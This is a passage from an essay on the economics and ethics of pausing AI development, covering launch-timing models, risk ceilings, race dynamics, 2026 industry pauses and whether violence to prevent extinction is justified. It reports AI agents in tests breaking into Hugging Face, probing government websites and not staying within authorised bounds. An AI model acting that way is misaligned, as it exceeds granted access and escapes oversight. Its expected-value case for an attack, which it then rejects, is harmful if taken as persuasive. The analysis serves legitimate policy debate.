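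In most of the scenarios that Jones considers, the government should spend at least 1 per cent of GDP a year (about $300 billion for the United States), even if it gives future generations no weight. The amount depends on how large the risk is, how much of it spending can remove, and whether later generations count. An investment newsletter, *preventing the terminator scenario*, gives some figures from the model. In the main scenario, where spending can remove half the risk, the best amount is about four times what the American government spends on defence. It falls to 8.3 per cent of GDP a year if the danger over the next ten years is half as large, and to 5.9 per cent if spending can remove only a fifth of the risk. Counting children and grandchildren raises it to 29.5 per cent.

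Nobody knows whether spending on that scale would reduce the risk by anything like the assumed amount. Safety research needs trained people and access to the most capable systems, and both would soon run short if the budget suddenly rose to hundreds of billions of dollars. The value of $10 million per life also comes from choices about small risks, and may not hold for larger ones. Someone who pays $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death may not be able to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 per cent chance. The case for spending much more doesn't depend on the largest figures, though, and Shulman and Thornley reach a similar conclusion from ordinary cost-benefit analysis.

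Spending may also work better against some dangers than others. Gilson (2026) reports that Jones worries about two worst cases: someone uses AI to make a virus that kills everyone, or a superintelligence wipes people out, perhaps without malice. Vaccines and air filters would help against the virus even if AI development continued at full speed. They would do little against a superintelligence, so the choice between spending money and slowing AI development is much harder to avoid in that case.

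### How long to wait if future people count

The previous section used the yearly risk that a person dies to calculate how long people should wait, which was 9.4 years in one central case. Someone who cares mainly about humanity's long-term future should instead use the yearly risk that everyone dies, which is far smaller. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, attributes the resulting condition for waiting to both Binder (2021) and Bostrom.

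Suppose wars, pandemics and other dangers carry a 0.1 per cent chance of existential catastrophe each year, and that a successful launch of superintelligence would permanently remove this risk. Each year of delay then exposes humanity to another 0.1 per cent risk, but gives safety research time to make the launch more likely to succeed. Delay is worthwhile as long as each year raises the chance of success by more than 0.1 per cent of its current value.

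If *P* is the risk of a launch now, *r* the rate at which research lowers that risk and *h* the background hazard, the chance of success grows at a rate of *rP*/(1 − *P*). It equals the background hazard when

*P* = *h*/(*h* + *r*).

If the background hazard is 0.1 per cent a year and research lowers the launch risk by 10 per cent a year, humanity should launch when that risk has fallen to about 1 per cent. Starting from 50 per cent, that takes 39 years. Someone who cares only about her own lifespan would launch after nine and a half years, at a risk of 19 per cent. The longer wait gives humanity a 95 per cent chance of surviving both the wait and the launch, compared with 80 per cent for the shorter one, but few people now over fifty would live to see the launch. On these assumptions, the choice between existential risk and present harm depends only on whose future counts.

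As in Bostrom's model, the longest waits come when research is fairly slow, but in this model they are far longer. If research lowers the risk by only 0.1 per cent a year, people should launch immediately. At 1 per cent a year they should wait about 170 years, and at 50 per cent, 11 years. Nobody has measured this rate, and a forecast that is wrong by a factor of ten can change the best launch date by more than a century.

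Humanity should launch sooner if the background danger is higher. If that danger is 1 per cent a year instead of 0.1, humanity should launch after 17 years, at a risk of 9 per cent. A government that cares mostly about its own survival may use the higher figure even when the danger to humanity is much lower, because a war could destroy its country without killing everyone. It would then launch at a risk several times too high for the rest of the world.

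The acceptable risk and the wait also depend on how much background danger AI would remove. If a successful launch only halved the 0.1 per cent hazard, the acceptable risk would fall to about half a per cent and the wait would grow to 46 years. This calculation uses the formula from the previous section, with humanity's hazard in place of a person's risk of death.

Alarmingly, the model implies that people should launch superintelligence at once if safety research stopped making progress while the risk was still 90 per cent. A constant background hazard will eventually kill everyone, so a 10 per cent chance of lasting safety is better than none. This conclusion assumes that the background hazard would never fall without superintelligence. If people could make the world safe another way, they would not need to take that gamble.

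### Whether growth can end the danger

Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a reason to think the hazard could fall. In their model, new technology makes the world more dangerous unless people give up some consumption for safety, by paying for protection or banning risky products. While people are poor, they value extra consumption too highly to give any up, so the danger grows. Once they are rich enough, they give up a growing share of what they could consume, and the danger shrinks. Economists call this rise and fall a Kuznets curve, and some think pollution follows one as countries develop.

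Risk aversion makes Jones's planner refuse to gamble on growth, but it makes growth more protective in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model. If risk aversion is 1 or lower in their model, the hazard never falls fast enough for humanity to have any chance of lasting indefinitely. Above 1, extra consumption loses value quickly enough for people to buy the safety they need.

The simulation starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible, and uses a risk aversion of 1.5. Today's hazard is set at 0.1 per cent a year and starts to fall around 2050. In the simulation, humanity has about a 65 per cent chance, from now on, of never suffering a catastrophe of its own making. A sudden jump to the technology and wealth expected ten years from now would raise that chance by about 0.7 percentage points.

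That benefit is small compared with many estimates of the danger from AI. An extra 1.1 per cent chance of a single AI disaster from the leap would cancel it out. Delay would also have only a small effect. On the same figures, halting technological progress for ten years and then resuming as before would lower the chance of survival by about 0.65 percentage points. A permanent halt would eventually be fatal, because the hazard of 0.1 per cent a year would never go away, but almost nobody who proposes a pause in AI wants to halt all technology permanently.

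The argument for speed is weaker still for transition risk, since running a dangerous experiment earlier doesn't make it safer. If doing several at once makes each more dangerous, for example because the same safety team has to check them all, speed adds to the risk. Trammell and Aschenbrenner find that with good policy, speed can still be the better choice, because a richer and faster-changing society takes more precautions. But in their formula, one precaution can protect against many experiments at once, as testing wastewater for new diseases might. They accept that the formula doesn't fit safety equipment that every laboratory must buy for itself, and much of the testing of AI systems is probably more like that equipment than like wastewater testing.

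The newest version of Trammell and Aschenbrenner's paper keeps the main conclusion. According to its abstract, the growth rate with the least risk is "typically positive and may easily be high". A business newsletter, 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), took the paper to mean that slowing down doesn't reduce long-term risk. But according to a passage it quotes from the paper, permanent stagnation can lower the risk from new experiments, and faster growth raises this risk if the danger increases more than proportionally with the rate of experimentation. In that case, a society can grow faster than the rate that minimizes risk.

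Trammell and Aschenbrenner also show why their result depends on all technology speeding up together. In their example, protective measures improve on a fixed schedule while dangerous technology can advance faster or slower. If dangerous technology grows slowly enough, humanity may survive forever, but if it outpaces the protection, catastrophe becomes certain. A pause that held back only the most dangerous AI systems, and left vaccines and safety research alone, could therefore reduce risk even if their main result is right. They say they aren't arguing against regulation, and that risk reduction should be well targeted and sacrifice little general progress.

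People who oppose a pause may reply that advanced AI could speed up all other technologies, including protective ones, so a pause would slow the whole economy and delay some of the wealth that pays for safety. This is a fair reply if governments spend the wealth as the model assumes, but Trammell and Aschenbrenner note that real policy may be far from optimal. If a rich society spent nothing on safety, its risk would keep rising. Some critics of an earlier version of the model also doubted that one equation for the hazard could support such a large conclusion.

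### How each assumption changes the answer

The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time. "Slower" means the change increases willingness to slow AI or reject a risky launch, and "faster" means it reduces that willingness.

| Assumption | Usual effect | Example | When the effect reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher risk aversion | Slower | Raising it from about 1 to 3 cuts the acceptable risk for 10% growth from 35% to 1.9% | Richer people also buy more safety, so growth in general becomes more protective |
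| Heavier discounting of the future | Faster, if AI brings only wealth | The acceptable risk of a singularity rises from 3.1% to 7.1% | If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk falls from 91% to 30% |
| More weight on future people | Slower | Launch at a risk of 1% after 39 years, not at 19% after nine and a half | If the choice is now or never and AI would permanently enlarge the population |
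| Higher background risk | Faster | Raising it from 0.1% to 1% a year raises the acceptable launch risk from 1% to 9% | If AI wouldn't remove the background risk |
| Faster safety progress | Slower at first | Raising it from 0.1% to 1% a year lengthens the best wait from nothing to 170 years | Very fast progress makes a short wait enough, such as 11 years at 50% a year |

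## What do uncertainty, rivals and badly made pauses change?

The calculations of how long to wait are for a single decision-maker who can freely choose a launch date, but real developers have rivals. Suppose a company could launch now at a 30 per cent risk of catastrophe, or spend a year cutting the risk to 20 per cent. If it waits, a less careful rival may overtake it and launch at a 35 per cent risk. Waiting then lowers the overall risk only if the chance of being overtaken is below two-thirds. If a year of research would cut the risk only to 28 per cent, that chance has to be below about 29 per cent. So a delay that looks good in a model can be a mistake if the rival is closer, or the research less useful, than in the model.

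### How a pause can backfire

Bostrom lists fourteen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm beyond delaying AI's benefits. He calls them "many and quite plausible" but doesn't estimate how likely any of them is, so the list is more useful for designing a pause than for deciding whether to have one.

A national ban could push AI development towards less scrupulous companies, less cooperative states or secret laboratories. An exemption for national security would move it from civilian firms to the military, where there is less public scrutiny and more interest in destructive uses. Advocates of a pause can answer that this is a reason to include everyone. Yudkowsky and Soares want a worldwide ban that covers the computing infrastructure as well as the AI. How states would enforce such a treaty is a separate question, but training the most capable systems takes enormous data centres,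 and Gan cites research arguing that outsiders can detect and monitor computing on that scale. Bostrom more modestly suggests that if American and Chinese projects were about equally advanced, both countries could suspend large training runs for a fixed period and let inspectors check that their biggest centres were idle.

Computing power may also build up during a pause. If chips and algorithms keep improving, developers can use all the improvements at once when the pause ends, and AI may then advance more suddenly and rapidly than if nobody had stopped. This is called an overhang. Yudkowsky and Soares would prevent it by stopping research on algorithms too, which would make the ban much broader.

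In one version of Gan's model, a laboratory pauses for a year at the start of a dangerous period, learns nothing about safety, and resumes with four times the computing power. The risk of catastrophe falls by 4.7 percentage points because the laboratory spends less time at each of the later, more dangerous stages. This result assumes that going twice as fast only doubles the monthly danger from new steps. If haste makes each step more dangerous, the extra computing power could do the harm that Bostrom fears. Even under Gan's assumption, a pause that yields no safety lessons raises the risk if it begins after about the thirteenth month of an eighteen-month period.

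Enforcing a pause requires inspectors and legal powers, which a government could later use for something else. Bostrom worries about a shift towards totalitarianism. Advocates can fairly reply that enforcement would at first mean watching a few companies with giant data centres, which is much less intrusive than watching what people do at home. But a long pause might last until dangerous AI could run on ordinary computers, and governments would then have to choose between watching everybody and giving up the pause.

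A pause that comes too early may seem pointless, which makes people less willing to accept one later when it would help. Unheeded warnings can have the same effect if no catastrophe follows. Advocates can correctly answer that a 10 per cent risk leads to no catastrophe nine times out of ten, so the lack of one doesn't show that the warning was wrong, but voters may still hold it against them. A failed campaign for a pause can still do some good, and Bostrom thinks it might increase funding for safety research as a more acceptable alternative.

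Finally, a short pause may become permanent. To prevent this, advocates can set an end date or let development resume once a system meets a safety standard. But the end date may arrive before the safety work is finished, and Bostrom doubts that anyone could specify the standard precisely enough. Yudkowsky and Soares propose a treaty with no end date, though Bostrom notes that they seem to want superintelligence eventually.

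Bostrom finds it relatively attractive for the leading developer to pause by using some or all of its lead to take extra precautions. This kind of pause needs no new regulator, and it ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But he thinks the current leader, whoever it is, is a few months ahead. The pause least likely to backfire may therefore be too short to achieve much.

### A limit on danger and a limit on delay

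Regulators who want to slow AI down would like to promise both a limit on the danger and a deadline for the slowdown. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives the example of limiting existential risk to 1 per cent per company per month, as judged by outside assessors. The deadline is meant to keep a rival from taking the lead. The group estimates that if the leading country stopped improving its AI, its closest rival would need about a year to catch up.

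Gan shows that nobody can guarantee both promises without knowing how much danger a month of safety research removes. Meeting a strict ceiling takes little time if each month removes a lot, but could take years if it removes little.

Gan's scenario starts with an AI that can do all of a software engineer's work and ends with one that outperforms top human experts at virtually all mental tasks. At full speed this takes 18 months, with a 75 per cent chance that people irreversibly lose control. The deadline is 12 months later, at 30 months. The ceiling on three companies' combined hazard is about 4.9 per cent a month, or 1.6 per cent each.

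Without any safety research, the danger of merely operating the final system would be 57 times the ceiling, so researchers would have to halve it almost six times. If all the laboratory's computing power went into safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months, and reaching the ceiling would take about 17 months. If the research were less than 0.57 times as productive as the scenario assumes, even 30 months would be too short, and no rule would allow both promises to be kept.

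One policy that can keep them is to spend the first year putting all the laboratory's computing power into safety research. That computing power quadruples during the year, so the laboratory can then follow the original development schedule, a year late, with an eighth of its computing power instead of half, and put the rest into safety. This works as long as the research is at least 0.69 times as productive as assumed. At that productivity, the risk of catastrophe is 8 per cent, compared with 75 per cent at full speed. Customers get nothing for 30 months, so they lose 13 per cent of the value of the services they would have received over five years.

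Comparing 8 with 75 per cent understates the benefit, because the 75 per cent figure is based on more productive research than the 8 per cent figure. At 0.69 times that productivity, Gan's formulas give a risk of roughly 88 per cent at full speed. The table compares several policies at the scenario's level of productivity.

| Policy | Productivity needed to keep both promises | Services lost over two years | Services lost over five years | Risk of catastrophe |
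|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | – | None | None | 75% |
| A year of safety research, then all spare computing power to safety | 0.69 | All | 13% | 2% |
| A year of safety research, then the usual 5% to safety | 1.08 | 51% | 4.7% | 9% |
| Seven and a half months of safety research, then 40% to safety | 1.00 | 52% | 4.1% | 8% |

The policy in the last row requires the smallest sacrifice from customers, but it exceeds the ceiling if safety research is even slightly less productive than assumed. Better evidence about productivity would be valuable because a regulator who could rule out the bad cases could ask customers to give up much less.

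The 18 months, the 75 per cent and the year of delay are judgements by the AI Futures Project, not measurements. The productivity of safety research comes from another of its judgements, that a regime of strict safety assessments would cut the risk from 75 to about 40 per cent. Gan treats this regime as a 12-month pause and works backwards, which implies that each month of research at the usual level removes 8.3 per cent of all later danger, an effect nobody has observed.

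Other estimates of the danger are much lower. Gan cites a group of forecasters who put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI at 25 per cent by 2100, and surveys in which the median AI researcher gave 5 to 10 per cent. A lower starting risk wouldn't change the productivity each policy needs, because Gan lowers the ceiling along with it. But customers would give up the same 13 per cent of services to remove a much smaller danger. If the period of rapid progress lasted 36 months instead of 18, they would give up 43 per cent under the same kind of policy.

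A monthly ceiling also protects less than it seems to. A hazard of 4.9 per cent a month adds up to a 77 per cent chance of catastrophe over 30 months. The policies in the table do much better because they keep the hazard well below the ceiling most of the time.

Slowing down isn't enough by itself either. In Gan's scenario, regulators limit the share of computing power that goes into making AI more capable, but safety research achieves nothing. The limit raises the risk of catastrophe by 5.4 points because people live with dangerous systems for longer.

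Gan and Bostrom also differ on when to pause. Bostrom favours a late pause, when researchers can study the finished system. In Gan's main scenario, the best time is the beginning, when the system is still fairly harmless and everything researchers learn makes all later systems safer. A 12-month pause at that point cuts the risk from 75 to 15 per cent if the computing power it frees goes into safety. A later pause is clearly better only if research becomes more productive as AI improves and much of what researchers learned from weaker systems stops being useful. In Gan's example where both are true, waiting nine months to begin the pause lowers the final risk only from 30 to 27 per cent.

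Gan also assumes that the laboratory obeys the rule and that assessors can measure the hazard. A real regulator would have to enforce a ceiling on a hazard that experts can't agree how to estimate.

### Waiting to find out

A delay can be worthwhile even if it doesn't make a technology safer, because people may learn whether it is dangerous. Suppose a new technology is equally likely to be safe or harmful. If it is safe, it brings benefits worth 10 a year for 20 years. If it is harmful, it does irreversible damage of 150. Adopting it immediately has an expected value of 0.5 × 200 − 0.5 × 150 = 25, which is better than never adopting it. But if a year of testing would reveal whether it is safe, waiting and adopting it only if it is has an expected value of 0.5 × 190 = 95.

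The case for waiting depends heavily on the damage being irreversible. Suppose the harmful kind does the same damage gradually, at 7.5 a year, and the damage stops as soon as people give the technology up. They can then adopt it immediately, find out after a year whether it is harmful, and give it up if it is. This is worth 0.5 × 200 − 0.5 × 7.5 = 96.25, slightly more than waiting.

In the irreversible case, a year in which nobody learns anything reduces the value of adopting from 25 to 20. Bostrom points out that good tests are also useless if the people in charge won't change their plans when a system fails. So anyone arguing for a pause should say what people would learn during it and who would act on what they learn.

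Economists have studied how quickly to adopt a technology while society is still learning about its harms, including in Acemoglu and Lensman's *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2024). Gan, Koh and Sanguanmoo's *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) shows that when a regulator does not know how that learning will go, an adaptive speed limit gives the best guarantee in the worst case. A speed limit has an advantage over a complete halt when people learn mostly from use. For example, a hospital that tries an AI system on a few patients, with doctors checking its advice, can discover mistakes before thousands of people depend on it.

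This works only if a small trial stays small. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into the AI company Hugging Face. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* describes attacks on systems the agents had not been told to target. If a far more capable system escaped from a test, people might not learn that it was dangerous until it was too late to stop it.

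### Building it first because others will

Some developers think AI could be catastrophic and build it anyway. They argue that someone will build it regardless, so a careful company should get there first. Amodei (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, makes a similar argument in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He thinks that staying out of the field would deny people AI's benefits or leave the technology to authoritarian governments, but that rushing would also be reckless. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has tried to show that a careful company can succeed commercially, so that its competitors have to compete on safety too.

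The argument needs four premises:

- Others will build the technology anyway.
- The company really would be more careful than they are.
- Its entry won't make everyone hurry.
- Finishing first will prevent the others from launching something more dangerous.

Suppose a careless developer, left alone, would build a system with a 20 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe. A careful company, whose system would have a 10 per cent chance, joins the race with an even chance of winning. If only the winner launches its system, joining lowers the overall risk from 20 to 15 per cent.

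The following cases change one premise at a time. If the careless developer had only a 60 per cent chance of succeeding by itself, the risk without the careful company would be 12 per cent, and joining would increase it. If competition makes both companies take less care, adding six percentage points to the risk of each system, the total risk is 21 per cent. If both companies launch their systems regardless of who finishes first, people face both dangers, and the total risk is 28 per cent. If the supposedly careful company is no more careful than its rival, joining does not reduce the risk.

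*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) models several teams racing to build the first powerful AI, each able to go faster by neglecting safety. Adding teams or increasing the hostility between them can make a disaster more likely. More surprisingly, the danger also increases when teams know more about one another's progress. A company that enters the race may therefore make its competitors less careful, even if it never neglects safety itself.

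Amodei hopes for the opposite, a "race to the top" in which companies win by being safer. This could happen if customers and governments rewarded safety. But he also warns in his essay that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom, and he now thinks companies must slow down, so he doesn't seem very confident that competition was making AI safe enough.

The argument about authoritarian rivals also depends on how close they are. If China were about to overtake the United States, an American pause might not prevent anything. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, thinks China is too far behind for Western companies to lose their lead by slowing down. The AI Futures Project puts the leading country's advantage at only four to eight months. A larger lead weakens the case for hurrying, so anyone who says that China is far behind and that America must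 not slow down needs to explain why both are true.

The argument is also convenient for the people who make it. If it is right, an ambitious developer has a duty to do the work most likely to make him rich and famous. Haggstrom suspects that Amodei is moved more by glory and ambition than by money, and warns that high intelligence doesn't protect anyone from motivated reasoning. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to go public when Amodei called for a slowdown. A company in the lead can profit from speed, but also from rules that make it harder for others to catch up.

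A self-interested person can still be right, but people who don't stand to profit should check the argument's premises. A sincere developer should also welcome any verifiable agreement that binds its rivals, because the argument gives it no reason to hurry once they have stopped.

### Who was willing to slow down in 2026

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards the company must add as its models become more capable. Anthropic had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* that the February 2026 version dropped this pledge, and that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This avoids the mistake of stopping alone while a less careful company takes over. But it also lets Anthropic continue when the race is close,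 which is when companies are most tempted to neglect safety.

A slower pace also had support outside company policies, including an open letter in July called *Pacing the Frontier*. OpenAI's first pause came after the attack on Hugging Face. Axios (2026), in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, reported in August that the company had stopped reinforcement learning, in which models learn by trial and error, for two weeks on systems it was preparing to release.

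In September OpenAI paused again, after its agents had probed American government websites. *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (Associated Press, 2026) reported that the company would resume only when confident it had additional safeguards. *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (Reuters, 2026) then reported that OpenAI had given up plans to release its GPT-6.1 Astra model in October. In tests, the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorised to do.

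These decisions show that a leading company will sometimes accept a real commercial cost to reduce danger. But OpenAI made them in response to failures it had already seen, and it decided for itself when it was safe to continue. Someone who worries that nobody would survive the first failure needs a company to stop before it has seen one.

Amodei asked for something broader in September. He wanted companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models, without halting training, so that safety work could keep up. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* describes his plan:

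- Each leading company gives outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its own employees, so that they can check its practices and report incidents.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes this difficult.
- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones.

Anthropic committed itself only to outside evaluation and made the rest of the plan depend on others. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company*, reported that the access would be permanent. Evaluators can discover whether a company is keeping its promises, and any later agreement would need such checks. But they don't slow anything down, so evaluation was the least burdensome part of the plan.

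Amodei thinks that even an extra year or two spent on making AI do what people intend could greatly reduce the danger. The AI Futures Project thinks the leading country can't spare as long as two years. Amodei would protect the lead by restricting China's access to advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and he insists that no slowdown should let China overtake the United States and its allies.

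Sam Altman agreed that the industry should pace itself and promised that OpenAI would accept outside evaluators too. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, wrote "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither man endorsed the whole plan. It adds that Anthropic had filed draft papers for a share offering and that xAI had raised $20 billion to speed up its AI development.

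According to Outlook India, Musk later said that research was unlikely to slow down, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. This would reduce misuse by customers. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in a test, so keeping a product off the market wouldn't have stopped them. The public would wait longer for the benefits, while much of the danger would continue inside the laboratories.

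The two governments whose agreement matters most both rejected the proposal. Alberto reports that President Trump said "whoever wins AI wins" and that Xi Jinping called the plan a "Cold War playbook". The *Global Times*, a Chinese state newspaper, described it as an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. China's reaction is easy to understand, because under Amodei's terms it would have to cooperate on safety while accepting that it must stay behind.

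Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, didn't think the whole industry needed to slow down. *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (ETV Bharat, 2026) reported that he pointed to Meta's own decision to hold back a model. He was willing to delay a product when Meta saw a problem with it, but he didn't want a limit on every company.

By November, Amodei had turned to legislation. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes principles for AI laws and describes what Anthropic has done voluntarily to follow them. Amodei objects to treating AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the danger depends on how carefully people build and govern it. This is a fair criticism of models in which developers can only decide when to launch. His point also strengthens the case for binding rules, since a careful company can't make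 its competitors' systems safe. A law covering every American developer would stop them from citing one another as a reason to hurry, but they could still cite China as a reason.

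## May a person break ordinary moral rules to prevent extinction?

Someone who expects AI to kill everyone before laws to prevent it can pass may wonder whether she has to wait for them. The argument for not waiting is that extinction would kill 8 billion people, while a murder or an act of sabotage harms far fewer, so such an act would do more good than harm if it prevented extinction. The more likely extinction is, the stronger this argument seems.

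Her opponents can use the same argument. Someone who thinks AI will cure most diseases can hold anyone who delays it responsible for millions of deaths. In *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, the blogger thezvi reports that some supporters of faster AI have threatened its critics on these grounds. If high stakes were enough to excuse violence, both sides could feel justified in attacking each other, and at least one would be hurting people by mistake.

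### What the argument takes for granted

The argument assumes that the danger is real. The median AI researcher in the surveys Gan cites put the risk at 5 to 10 per cent, so someone who is almost certain of extinction disagrees with most people in the field.

The act would also have to work. Even if AI is extremely dangerous, hurting a particular person might not reduce the danger, since companies replace people and rivals carry on. Milder measures would have to be insufficient too, which is hard to argue while parliaments are still debating AI laws and companies sometimes pause voluntarily.

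The person acting must judge all of this correctly, probably without help. Someone planning a crime can't openly ask critics to check her reasoning, so she is likely to rely only on her own judgment and that of people who already agree with her.

Doubts about these assumptions don't defeat the argument by themselves. Suppose she thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that AI will otherwise kill everyone, a 1 per cent chance that her act would stop it, and a 10 per cent chance that nothing milder would. Multiplying these gives a one in 2,000 chance that her act is what saves humanity. With 8 billion lives at stake, that is 4 million lives saved in expectation. A good reply to the argument has to explain why this figure shouldn't decide the matter.

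### Counting all the consequences

Act consequentialism is the view that an act is right if no other available act would have better consequences. It allows murder in principle, but the calculation above leaves out the chance that violence makes extinction more likely.

Suppose an attack has a 10 per cent chance of lowering the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point and a 20 per cent chance of raising it by the same amount. The expected effect is to raise the risk by a hundredth of a percentage point, which amounts to 800,000 expected deaths in addition to the victim's. A consequentialist must also compare the attack with the best alternative rather than with doing nothing. An attacker imprisoned for twenty years gives up time she could have spent doing research or persuading voters.

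These considerations count against almost any real attack. But if she swaps the two probabilities, so that success is twice as likely as backfiring, the same calculation comes out in favor of the attack. A person who is already angry or desperate will probably choose probabilities that support what she wants to do.

Many consequentialists therefore recommend firm rules in everyday life. In *Moral Thinking* (1981), the philosopher R. M. Hare imagined an archangel with perfect knowledge and no bias, who could work out the best act in every case. Ordinary people can't, so they usually do better by following good rules than by trying to calculate when to break them. On this view, a person who refuses even to consider murder will do more good over her life than one who judges each case separately.

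### When a constraint gives way

Some philosophers think the constraint against killing innocent people is absolute. On this view, nobody may kill an innocent person to prevent extinction, however likely the killing is to work, and even if the victim would otherwise die along with everyone else. Many people find this too strict.

Absolute constraints are also hard to apply to risky acts. If they forbid any act that might kill an innocent person, nobody may drive a car. Frank Jackson and Michael Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, show that forbidding only acts above a certain level of risk, such as 5 per cent, leads to contradictions. For example, this limit permits two separate acts that each have a 3 per cent chance of killing someone, yet it forbids doing both, because together they carry a risk of 5.9 per cent. The problem matters for AI developers too. A company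 that launches a system with a 10 per cent chance of killing everyone isn't trying to kill anyone, but it is hard to see why a constraint against killing would not apply to the launch.

Threshold deontology is a compromise in which moral rules hold until obeying them would be catastrophic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Deontological Ethics* gives an example in which a person may not torture someone to save two lives but may do so to save a thousand. Michael Walzer's idea of a "supreme emergency" applies similar reasoning to governments at war.

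An engineer at a failing dam can save a town of 50,000 people by opening a gate, but the water will drown a farmer who lives beside the channel. Most people would probably think he may open it. A threshold deontologist can agree and still say that he may not drown the farmer to save two people, whereas a simple consequentialist would say he should open the gate in both cases.

Any exact threshold seems arbitrary. If it is 1,000 lives, the engineer may kill the farmer to save 1,000 people from drowning but not to save 999. A sliding threshold, which requires a larger catastrophe to excuse a worse wrong, is more plausible but no more precise. This vagueness isn't a decisive objection, because we often have to act on vague distinctions. For example, we know not to leave a two-year-old alone, even though there is no exact age at which a child becomes able to look after herself.

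Extinction is a more serious test because eight billion deaths would exceed any reasonable threshold. A threshold deontologist should therefore allow one killing that was certain to prevent them. In practice, the killer would only be speculating that the death would prevent extinction. If the threshold is a million *expected* lives, a one-in-8,000 chance of saving humanity would be enough, and the attacker's one-in-2,000 chance passes easily. The constraint would then protect hardly anyone, because a person planning nearly any crime connected with AI might believe it had a chance that large.

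A more defensible version lets a person break the constraint only when the catastrophe is very likely without the act and the act is very likely to prevent it. The engineer, who can see the water rising and knows what the gate does, meets both conditions. Even if the attacker's guesses were right, she would leave her victim dead and humanity no safer 1,999 times out of 2,000. This version needs a cut-off for "very likely", so it inherits some of the problems that Jackson and Smith describe, but no plausible cut-off would be as low as one in 2,000.

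She might answer that the head of an AI company isn't innocent, because he is endangering everybody. People may use force to defend others, and someone who shoots a gunman to save his hostages has usually done nothing wrong. However, this defence generally requires the threat to be imminent and the force to be necessary. Killing a chief executive wouldn't end the danger, as shooting the gunman does, because the company would appoint another. A court or a parliament can also restrain a company, though neither could rescue the hostages in time.

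### Why one mistaken group is enough

Suppose 20 well-meaning groups are considering the same harmful act, and each independently has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly concluding that it would do good. The chance that none of them makes the mistake is 0.95 to the power of 20, or 36 per cent. There is therefore a 64 per cent chance that at least one group acts, and one may be enough to do the damage. With 100 groups, the chance that at least one acts is over 99 per cent.

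Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg (2016) call this problem *The Unilateralist's Curse*. It resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the person who most overestimates an object's value tends to win it and pay too much. When any group can act alone, the group that acts is likely to be the one that most overestimates the benefits. To bring the overall chance of a mistake back to 5 per cent, each of the 20 groups would have to cut its own chance to about 0.25 per cent.

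The 64 per cent figure holds only if the groups make their mistakes independently and nobody learns from anyone else's decision. Groups that read the same arguments may make the same mistakes, which lowers the chance that any of them acts but raises the chance that several act at once. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend a principle of conformity, under which people in this position should lean towards what the group as a whole would decide. They can do this by discussing the evidence, voting or deferring to a body with the authority to choose.

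Other people's disagreement is evidence against a person's judgement. Suppose three people have studied an act, and each judges correctly 95 per cent of the time, whether the act is good or harmful. One thinks it is good and the other two think it is harmful. If good and harmful were equally likely initially and the three judged independently, the chance that the act is good is only 5 per cent. The person in favour should therefore hold back, even though she is usually right and her reasoning seems sound to her.

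Conforming can be a mistake, because a lone dissenter is sometimes right. An employee who reveals that her company hid a failed safety test may be acting against the judgement of all her colleagues. But others can investigate her claim and correct it if it is wrong, whereas nobody can undo a killing, so it is reasonable to demand far more agreement before an irreversible act. The same reasoning applies to companies. If 20 developers could each launch a superintelligence, the first to launch might well be the one that had most underestimated the danger.

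### Yudkowsky's case against violence

Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks superintelligence built with present methods would almost certainly kill everyone, so his view of violence is a useful test of whether a high estimated risk of extinction justifies it. He has rejected violence for different reasons at different times.

Yudkowsky argued in *Ends Don't Justify Means (Among Humans)* (2008) that evolution has left people prone to seize power while sincerely believing that they do so for everyone's benefit. Someone who concludes that a terrible act would serve the greater good should therefore suspect their own thinking. He said that in the trolley problem, a mind without this bias, such as a suitably designed AI, could rightly kill one person to save five. He refused to say the same of himself, because no human can be as sure of the facts as the puzzle requires.

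This argument is close to Hare's contrast between archangels and ordinary people. It would permit the killing if humans were more reliable, so it isn't an absolute constraint. Its strength is that it still applies to someone who feels certain her plan would work, because a biased person would feel certain too. It should also trouble developers who are convinced the world will be safer if they win the race.

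By 2022 Yudkowsky had become much more pessimistic. He published *Death with Dignity* on 1 April that year, and readers argued about how much of it was a joke. A colleague explained, and Yudkowsky agreed, that the title and the final answer were jokes but the pessimism was real. Others at his institute were often less pessimistic. In a survey about a year earlier, five of its researchers gave probabilities of failure from 66 to 98 per cent.

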